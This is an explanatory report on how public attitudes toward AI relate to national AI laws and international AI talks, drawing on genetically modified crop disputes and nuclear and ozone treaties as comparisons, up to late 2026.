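Countries with more worried publics don't always have stricter AI laws. Americans are more worried about AI than people in China are, but the United States has fewer binding national rules. China has regulated chatbots since 2023, while the US Congress has passed no general AI law.

### Six governments compared

The table lists the Ipsos benefit figure beside the main binding law in each place as of early December 2026. The European figure, from Malay Mail (2026), covers Western Europe rather than the EU. The South Korean and Japanese entries come from other questions (Ipsos's on excitement and GlobeScan's on danger), so their positions are approximate. Several laws measure a model's power by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it.

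| | More benefits than drawbacks | Main binding instrument | Duties on powerful models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 44% | AI Act (2024) | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Model duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028, after a delay |
| US, federal | 38% | No general AI law | None | House draft of June 2026, not enacted |
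| US, states | 38% (national) | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (both 2025) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | California's in force since January 2026, New York's from January 2027 |
| China | 85% | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion, with no FLOP threshold | In force, with broader legislation promised |
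| South Korea | (74% excited) | AI Basic Act (2024) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Japan | (12% of young adults call the dangers very serious) | AI Promotion Act (2025) | None, though companies should cooperate with the government | In force, without fines |
| India | 80% | Internet rules, amended in February 2026 | None | Labelling duties in force, wider guidelines voluntary |

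Optimism is a poor predictor of how much AI law a country has. The EU and India fit the idea that optimism leads to lighter rules, but China and the American federal government contradict it. South Korea is another counterexample, with a hopeful public and a binding law, although the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large company could easily afford.

Optimism does slightly better at predicting which places have binding duties aimed at severe dangers from the most powerful models. The EU, South Korea and two American states have them, while China and India, the two countries with the highest benefit figures, don't. But if the three with such rules were picked at random from the six, China and India would both be left out one time in five. California may also have passed its law because many of the leading AI companies are based there.

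### Why the EU delayed and Congress didn't act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

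Officials' reasons for the delay included Europe's competitiveness and the fact that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. They didn't cite rising optimism, although Stanford HAI reports that between 2022 and 2025 the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gained time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The package wasn't simply deregulation, since it also added a ban, which took effect in December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

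In the United States, the most ambitious federal proposal of 2026 would have added some AI rules and suspended others. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI.

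By September, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick result. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that the only measure that looked feasible before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Worried Americans have therefore got most of their AI laws from their states, and a federal compromise could remove some of those laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democratic victory won't end the patchwork of state rules but could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

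### How rules become more alike

Countries can adopt similar AI rules even when their publics differ in how optimistic they are about AI. Regulatory convergence has at least four causes, and public attitudes can influence some of them more than others.

**Market access.** A company that wants to sell in a large market must follow its rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU. Suppose applying an EU rule worldwide would cost a company $30 million a year, while maintaining a separate European version would cost $50 million. The company would sell the EU-compliant version everywhere, even in countries whose voters and governments never asked for the rule. It may then lobby its own government to impose the same rule on its competitors.

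The effect is strongest when a product is hard to split into regional versions. A developer trains a large model once, so a safety test for Europe also covers the model it sells elsewhere, but it can easily turn off a feature in one region. In 2024 both Apple and Meta held back AI products from Europe, citing its regulations. Worried European voters can keep EU rules strict, and so affect products in more hopeful countries. But enthusiastic Europeans who have to wait for new products may push for looser rules.

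Governments competing for industry may loosen their AI rules to attract investment or to keep companies from leaving. The official case for the EU's delay of its AI rules relied partly on this argument. A public that expects AI to bring jobs gives politicians a reason to offer light rules, whereas voters who oppose a local data centre make politicians less keen to attract the investment. Countries with hopeful publics could therefore end up with lighter rules than countries with worried ones, unless all governments fear losing companies enough to loosen their rules.

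Legislators borrow from existing laws because writing one from scratch is hard. South Korea's AI law, like the EU's, imposes extra duties on sensitive uses and sets a threshold for powerful models, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law. Public attitudes could influence whose laws they copy, since few politicians want to defend a law borrowed from a country their voters distrust.

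Laws tend to use phrases such as "appropriate risk management", and standards bodies write technical standards that explain to engineers what those phrases mean in practice. If several countries adopt the same standard, companies can run the same tests for all of them, even if the laws differ.

The EU shows how slow standard-setting can be. Its law presumes that a company following an official European standard complies with the matching legal duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. Developers of these models can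 follow a code of practice instead, but it doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

Public opinion probably matters least for AI standards, because hardly anyone follows the work of standards committees. It could still matter if voters objected to a standard because of who wrote it.

### Genetically modified crops

Europe and the United States have disagreed about genetically modified (GM) crops for about three decades, so their dispute is a useful test of whether trade and time remove a difference in attitudes.

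The US government decided in 1986 to regulate GM crops under existing laws, judging the product rather than how it was made. From 1992, the Food and Drug Administration treated most GM foods like other foods and invited companies to consult it voluntarily. Since the early 1990s, the EU has required approval before anyone grows or sells a GM crop. EU laws passed in 2003 added requirements to trace GM products through the supply chain and to label food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM.

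*Worlds Apart?* (Gaskell et al., 1999) compared surveys from Europe and the United States. Europeans were more opposed to GM food, and the paper suggested that one explanation was their lower trust in regulators. Mad cow disease was a recent reason for that distrust. British officials had assured people that beef was safe before acknowledging in 1996 that the disease had probably infected humans.

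Between October 1998 and May 2004, the EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006. It found that an undeclared EU moratorium had caused undue delay, and that six member states had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it did not rule against the EU's system of approving products one by one.

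The EU didn't appeal, and it had already resumed approving products. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, in exchange for regular talks. The United States asked for permission to retaliate, then suspended the request.

Winning the case did not give American companies a European market for GM seed. Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, but its farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize planted mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half banned it in all or part of their territory.

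European attitudes influenced what American farmers grew more than the WTO influenced what European farmers grew. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto dropped its plans for GM wheat, partly because American and Canadian farmers feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan. Because farmers wanted market access abroad, foreign customers' dislike of the product had much the same effect as a foreign law, and no American regulator had to change a rule.

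The rules have moved slightly closer since then, but it took decades. American food companies have had to disclose GM ingredients since 2022, under a 2016 law. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules.

Attitudes can't fully explain the difference. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of Americans thought GM food was generally unsafe to eat and 37% thought it was safe, yet American rules stayed permissive. By then a large industry and most maize and soya growers depended on those rules. An early difference in attitudes may have helped to make the two systems diverge, but they could stay different without it. If AI is similar, the rules that governments adopt in the next few years may outlast the opinions behind them.

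### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

The surveys on GM food suggest that trust in regulators matters separately from optimism about the technology. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives median results from 25 countries. The 2026 column updates them for seven middle-income countries, as reported in The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

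| Regulator | Trust it, 2025 | Don't trust it, 2025 | Trust it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

People in different sets of countries answered the question in 2025 and 2026, so the change between the two surveys is not a trend. The 2025 set included ten European countries, where trust in China was mostly low. In 2026, the places with the most trust in China included Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, describes a lead among 12 countries and regions, which is true only of the places surveyed.

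Even so, some real change is likely. Miner (2026) reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* that views of China had recently improved while views of the United States had worsened. Pew researcher Moira Fagan linked the new results on AI to China's better image in many middle-income countries.

A country's general image seems to matter more than people's feelings about AI in whether they trust it to regulate AI. In every country Pew surveyed in 2025 except the United States itself, people who liked the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked it trusted it to do so, compared with 12% of those who didn't. People who were mainly excited about AI also trusted the United States more than those who were mainly concerned, but in only 19 countries. In Brazil, the figures were 58% and 30%. Trust in China was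 higher among people who liked China in all 25 countries, and higher among those excited about AI in 15. Pew chose Turkey and Brazil as examples, so the gaps there may not be typical, but liking a country was linked to trust in more places than excitement about AI was.

Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively in 2025, and 76% didn't. In Japan, 7% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government (44%), even though the EU and the US have different AI laws.

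### Why distrust is harder to fix than disagreement

Trust matters most for mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's tests or certificates instead of repeating them. Distrust is a bigger obstacle here than differences in optimism.

Suppose that 10% of the AI models submitted to country A's regulator are dangerous, and that its tests catch 90% of those and fail no safe ones. Dangerous models then make up 1% of everything submitted and safe ones 90%, so the share of certified models that are dangerous is

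1 / (1 + 90) ≈ 1.1%

Country B is more worried about AI and will accept A's certificates only if at most 0.5% of certified models are dangerous. The two governments can negotiate about that. If A improves its tests until they catch 99% of dangerous models, the share falls to about 0.1%, which B can accept.

Now suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's regulator approves everything A's companies submit. B's estimate of the dangerous share rises to 5.8%. Stricter official tests barely help, because they matter only if the regulator uses them. Even a 99% detection rate lowers B's estimate only to 5.3%. B needs a way to check the regulator, such as sending its own inspectors or repeating some of the tests.

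Regulators have built this kind of trust before. The EU and the United States recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but only after officials on each side spent years assessing the other's inspectors. Regulators can also lose this trust. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the European aviation regulator carried out its own review of the plane instead of relying on the American one, even though European passengers had not become more pessimistic about flying.

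Officials make these agreements, and they may trust a foreign regulator either more or less than the public does. But a leader who proposed accepting Chinese safety certificates for AI would have to persuade a country where three-quarters of people distrust China on that subject.

### Labels are easier to agree on than catastrophe

Rules about AI-generated content have become more alike. China has required labels on such content since September 2025, South Korea since January 2026, India since February 2026 and the EU since August 2026, though some older systems in the EU have until December. Scores on the Ipsos benefit question range from 44% to 85% across these places, so the gap in attitudes did not prevent convergence. This is unsurprising, because large majorities in both China and the United States want companies to disclose their use of AI.

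Sexual deepfakes are another example. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI "nudification" apps among its prohibited practices. South Korea strengthened its criminal law on sexual deepfakes in 2024. The US Congress has passed little other legislation on AI, but in 2025 it made publishing such images without consent a crime.

Governments agree much less about severe dangers. The code of practice for the EU's rules covers loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. California's law concerns catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. China's main standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, business misconduct and individual rights. A separate Chinese framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but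 companies don't have to follow it.

Even places with similar laws set different thresholds for training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold but below those of California, New York and South Korea.

The consequences of failing to agree also depend on the risk. A country that labels deepfakes protects many of its own people whatever its neighbours do, and Europe and the United States disagreed about maize for decades with tolerable consequences. But if an AI system escapes human control in a country with weak rules, strict rules elsewhere may not help.

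Market access can't fully solve this problem, because it applies only to products that companies want to sell abroad. A laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally, or offer it only at home, without entering the European market. To cover such models, governments would need to regulate development itself in every country that can build them, or agree on limits that each could check.

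## What do earlier treaties show about countries that saw a danger differently?

States have agreed on limits they could check even when their publics saw the danger differently. The table compares three agreements that worked, at least for a time, with one the United States rejected.

| Agreement | Did publics agree beforehand? | Did leaders and experts? | What made up for the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
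| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Unknown, because Soviet citizens couldn't speak freely | Largely, about fallout | Leaving out underground tests |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unknown, for the same reason | Only after the Soviet leadership changed | Inspections and unequal cuts |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No | Most experts did, but governments only partly | Longer deadlines, trade measures and later payments |
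| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | No | Most experts did, but the US Senate objected | Emissions trading, which didn't satisfy the Senate |

Four well-known agreements can't show how often a difference in attitudes stops talks from starting at all.

### A test ban without inspections

Support for ending nuclear tests grew quickly after 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, recounts that people blamed the fallout for one fisherman's death, and that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a ban on all testing. Fallout crossed borders, so people could fear it without taking sides in the Cold War.

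Nobody really knows what Soviet citizens thought about nuclear testing. In 1960 a Soviet newspaper ran one of the country's first opinion polls, asking 1,000 people whether humanity could prevent a world war. About 97% said yes, which was also the official view. Outsiders could see more agreement between Soviet and Western specialists. In 1958 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people. American scientists who opposed testing were making similar arguments.

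Checking compliance was the main obstacle to a nuclear test ban. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, another encyclopedia entry, describes Western governments' fear that promises they couldn't check would be more dangerous than no treaty. The Soviet premier replied in 1956 that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, a disagreement much like the invented dispute over data centres in the two-level game.

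The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. Instead, they left underground tests out of the ban, because Western governments thought they needed inspectors to detect them. Countries can detect a test in the air without inspectors by collecting the debris it scatters outside the tester's territory. The final talks took less than a month, after eight years of failed efforts.

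The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and their fear probably mattered more than any change in public opinion. In the United States, public support came partly after the agreement. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty, but President Kennedy and a citizens' committee campaigned for it, and by September 1963 polls showed about 80% support.

The compromise weakened the treaty. The Nuclear Museum, an American history project, credits it with reducing fallout but quotes the historian Richard Rhodes as saying that it "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race". Both superpowers later carried out more tests underground than they had carried out before 1963. China and France refused to sign. China's leaders, who didn't yet have a bomb, saw more danger in lacking one than in fallout.

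### Missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun aiming new missiles of this kind at Western Europe, and NATO decided to station American ones there in response. In October 1983 well over a million people protested in West Germany and neighbouring countries. The American missiles began to arrive the next month, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

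Soviet citizens could protest only against American weapons, at rallies the state organised. When a small independent group in Moscow criticised both sides' arsenals in 1982, the police harassed and detained its members. Western leaders therefore faced public pressure that Soviet leaders didn't, and people now worry about the same asymmetry with AI.

Historians disagree about whether the protesters helped. They failed to stop NATO from deploying its missiles, and some people attribute the later Soviet concessions to NATO's firmness. But President Reagan's 1981 proposal to remove all such missiles, which became the basis of the treaty, was partly an attempt to reassure European voters. Both accounts may be right, since NATO deployed the missiles but also responded to the protesters' concerns.

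The treaty became possible because the Soviet leadership changed its position. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the arms race, and his generals feared American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles must also restrict American missile defence. Sakharov had publicly urged this step two weeks earlier, although the timing alone doesn't prove that he persuaded Gorbachev. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet policy in this period.

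Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty also provided for five types of on-site inspection, though the Soviet Union had refused far more limited inspection in 1963. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. These inspections let each government rely on the treaty without trusting the other government or knowing what its citizens thought.

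The inspections at Votkinsk ended in 2001, as scheduled under the treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Continuing the inspections might not have prevented this, because a different company developed the missile.

### Americans worried about ozone first

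The ozone case is a better test of differing public attitudes, because people in the United States and Western Europe could say what they thought. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tells the history in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

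Most European publics were relatively indifferent. Their governments, under pressure from industry, adopted voluntary measures, and Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFCs. Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's biggest producers, strongly influenced British policy. At first, this difference in concern between Europe and the United States prevented a treaty. European officials thought Americans had panicked, and the negotiations were still deadlocked in 1984.

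American worry eventually helped international agreement by changing what American companies wanted. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had dismissed the theory as speculation in the 1970s. But the aerosol ban had left American producers with less to lose from new rules and more reason to look for substitutes. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that competitors couldn't move production to places without rules. Sunstein considers its motives unclear, because it may also have wanted to protect its reputation, and CFCs weren't especially profitable. As in the dispute over genetically modified crops, consumers influenced companies before governments reached an agreement.

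Evidence narrowed the gap between governments. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans benefits worth $3,575 billion, at a cost of $21 billion, and that the benefits would be $1,373 billion even if the United States acted alone. The agency had an interest in a favourable result, but even if its estimate for acting alone were 50 times too high, the benefits would still exceed the cost.

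Europe wanted to freeze CFC use and the United States wanted to cut it by 95%. In Montreal in September 1987 they agreed to cut it by 50%. Public opinion in the two places seems to have become more alike afterwards. *Comparing perceptions of risk* lists a March 1990 poll in which 60% of Americans called damage to the ozone layer "very serious" and a May 1989 poll in which 56% of Britons were "very worried" about it. The questions differ, and neither poll measured opinion before 1987. But in 1990 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, spoke of recent success in convincing the public, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

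### What brought China and India in

China and India had less reason to worry about ozone. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, and both governments pointed out that countries with under a quarter of the world's population had caused over 90% of the problem. Both also wanted affordable refrigerators. Down To Earth's *Environment first, economy later, say Indians* (1992) reports that about 38% of 5,000 urban Indians surveyed considered the greenhouse effect and ozone loss serious. Respondents worried more about dirty water and air, and almost half would protect the environment even at some cost to growth. Comparable Chinese polls from the 1980s are hard to find.

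The original treaty, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year and stayed below that level. This limit was generous, since China and India, with nearly two billion people, or about 37% of the world's population, could together use almost 600,000 tonnes a year. That was about 60% of what the whole world produced just before the treaty.

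Trade measures made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later had to ban imports from them of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. From 1993, developing countries that were members could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Non-members could escape the import bans if they met the treaty's limits and reported their data.

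Neither China nor India had joined the treaty by June 1990, when its members met in London to strengthen it. They created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. The US government had opposed new money for such a fund but changed its position that month, partly at Thatcher's urging. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times article *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reports that the fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years. China said it intended to join, and a day later India's environment minister said she would recommend joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

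An invented example shows how the three measures work together. Suppose a government values its own contribution to saving the ozone layer at 2 and expects giving up CFCs to cost 10, so it would refuse to join without them. A ten-year delay, during which substitutes become cheaper, lowers the cost to 7, and a payment of 4 brings the net result of joining to 2 − 7 + 4 = −1. If staying out would cost it 2 in lost trade, joining is the smaller loss, and the government joins although it is no more worried about ozone than before.

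The timing suggests that money was decisive, because the delay and the trade measures were already in the 1987 text. But the trade restrictions were due to tighten in the following years, so the timing isn't conclusive. The payments were also smaller than India had hoped. India Environment Portal's *A depletion of faith* complains that India asked for about $2 billion and received $12–15 million. Still, about a decade after the treaty, the fund had allocated $570 million in more than 100 countries, with China as the largest recipient and India second, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*.

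In the earlier game about two rivals, paying an optimistic state to hold back could work only if the payer could verify that it was doing so. The Montreal Protocol relies on countries to report their own data, but scientists can check those reports independently by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

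### Kyoto

Ten years after Montreal, a difference in perceived danger helped weaken the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The protocol required rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions but set no limits for China or India. In July 1997, before the final talks, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any deal that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

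Americans were less alarmed about the climate than many Europeans were. In a Pew Research Center survey from around the time of the talks, only a quarter of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, down from 30% in a 1990 Gallup poll. But Sunstein mostly blames costs. Prominent studies predicted that the United States would pay more than it gained, while the ozone treaty had looked like a bargain. The two explanations overlap, because anyone who thinks the danger is small will also expect small benefits from reducing it.

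*Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) notes that the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while Britain did the reverse. National character therefore doesn't explain their positions.

The methods that had worked for ozone were also harder to use for climate change. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries that were worried about ozone loss could pay poorer, less worried countries to join. The reluctant country in the Kyoto negotiations was the United States, the richest in the world, and European governments could hardly have paid it to join or risked a trade war to force it.

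Agreement between publics doesn't seem to be enough either. In a survey commissioned by BBC World Service (2007), an average of 73% supported a deal in which developing countries would limit their emissions in return for money and technology, with majorities in all but two of the countries. One of the pollsters found it hard to imagine public opinion more favourable to action. Two years later, governments left the Copenhagen climate summit without a binding treaty.

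### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Giving up advanced AI would cost far more than giving up CFCs. American officials expected the ozone treaty to cost $21 billion, or about $60 billion in 2024 dollars, which is little more than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2024 alone. CFC producers could also sell a substitute that did nearly the same job, whereas a company that stops training more powerful models has nothing equivalent to sell. If the United States or China were reluctant to hold back, a fund of a few hundred million dollars would not persuade it, and the problem would look more like Kyoto than Montreal.

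The United States and the Soviet Union owned the weapons they agreed to destroy, while private companies develop most advanced AI. Private ownership didn't prevent the ozone treaty, and only a few companies can currently train the most powerful models. But once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it, and governments can't recall it the way they could shut down a chemical plant. The ozone treaty also came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI develops faster than environmental problems and involves more immediate competition.

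Experts also disagree more about the danger from AI than they did about ozone loss. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone and estimate how many people would get cancer, but there is no comparable measurement of how close AI is to escaping human control. This difference is smaller than it looks, because governments didn't need certainty to act on ozone. They signed the Montreal Protocol before a major scientific panel concluded in 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. But the hole was a visible warning that no country could easily dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

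AI may differ most from earlier treaty subjects in how hard it is to check compliance. A nuclear test in the air or a banned gas leaves traces in other countries, and a missile is a large physical object. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and inspectors can't tell what a model has learned by looking at the computer that holds it. The INF Treaty also banned all the missiles it covered, so a single one was proof of a violation, whereas an AI agreement would probably have to separate permitted systems from forbidden ones that run on the same chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that where scholars consider formal verification impractical, they look to other lessons from arms control, such as openness, shared norms and contact between experts. These could reduce mistrust but wouldn't reveal a secret project.

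Physical equipment is easier to check, because satellites can see the big data centres where companies train the most powerful models. Limiting these centres would be the closest equivalent to banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But developers might then spread the work over smaller sites or find methods that need less computing power, as the superpowers moved their tests underground.

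## Have differing attitudes affected international talks on AI safety?

Differing public attitudes have had little visible effect on international talks about AI safety. By early December 2026, governments had agreed to discuss AI's dangers, to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. The United States and China had not agreed to limit which models anyone may train. Negotiators and observers mostly blame this on rivalry, chip controls and distrust.

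### Summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, and other governments have held similar meetings since. The table also includes a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

| Meeting | What the signatories supported | Who signed, and who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Cooperation on risks that could be catastrophic | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
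| Seoul, May 2024 | Work on defining when a model's risks are severe | 27 countries and the EU. China attended but didn't sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive, open and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China. The United States and Britain refused |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Principles for responsible military use | 35 of 85 countries. The United States and China didn't sign |
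| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access, growth and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

Chinese optimism about AI was high and hardly changed throughout this period, so it can't explain why China signed three of the five statements and not the other two.

American opinion changed a little more, and the government's refusal in Paris coincided with the 2025 dip in pessimism in Gallup's polls. A simpler explanation for the refusal is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden three weeks earlier. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry.

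Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is more consistent with a worried public. The British government complained that the statement offered little practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Some critics suspected that the government mainly wanted to stay close to Washington.

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits on military AI but unwilling to restrict themselves while rivals moved ahead. This explanation is based on rivalry and applies to hopeful and worried countries alike.

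The summits also came to focus less on the dangers of AI. The British called theirs a safety summit, the French an action summit and the Indians an impact summit. India's hopeful public and need for growth may have influenced its choice of theme, but France had already moved away from safety, and the French are not especially hopeful about AI. The broader subject probably made the New Delhi statement easier to sign. Even so, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

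### Institutes and the United Nations

Technical cooperation has worked between countries whose publics view AI very differently. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The members included South Korea and Singapore, where the public is hopeful about AI, and the United States and Canada, where the public is worried. China wasn't a member. Membership seems to have reflected friendly relations between governments more than shared public attitudes toward AI.

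The network and the American institute both later dropped the word "safety" from their names. The new names suit a US administration that dislikes talk of AI danger.

The United Nations has tried to include every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI's risks and benefits, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This objection concerned who should govern AI, and even a public that wants more regulation at home may well share it.

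### Three Trump–Xi summits in 2026

During Joe Biden's presidency, American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had said it wanted to let AI launch them, so the statement required little compromise and few voters in either country would have objected.

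Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, describing a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Washington at first issued no similar statement. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang said the summit achieved almost nothing on science and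 technology.

The September summit in Washington produced more. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching announcements from the two governments of a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but that is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about the hypothetical superintelligence that treaty campaigners want to prevent.

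Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

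Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026) suggests that a near-disaster led to the two countries' channel on AI. CNN reported on 18 September that American special operations analysts had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot's report wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst stopped the operation. Negotiators met two days after CNN's story, which is suggestive, but neither government has linked the two events, and China had already announced the dialogue in May.

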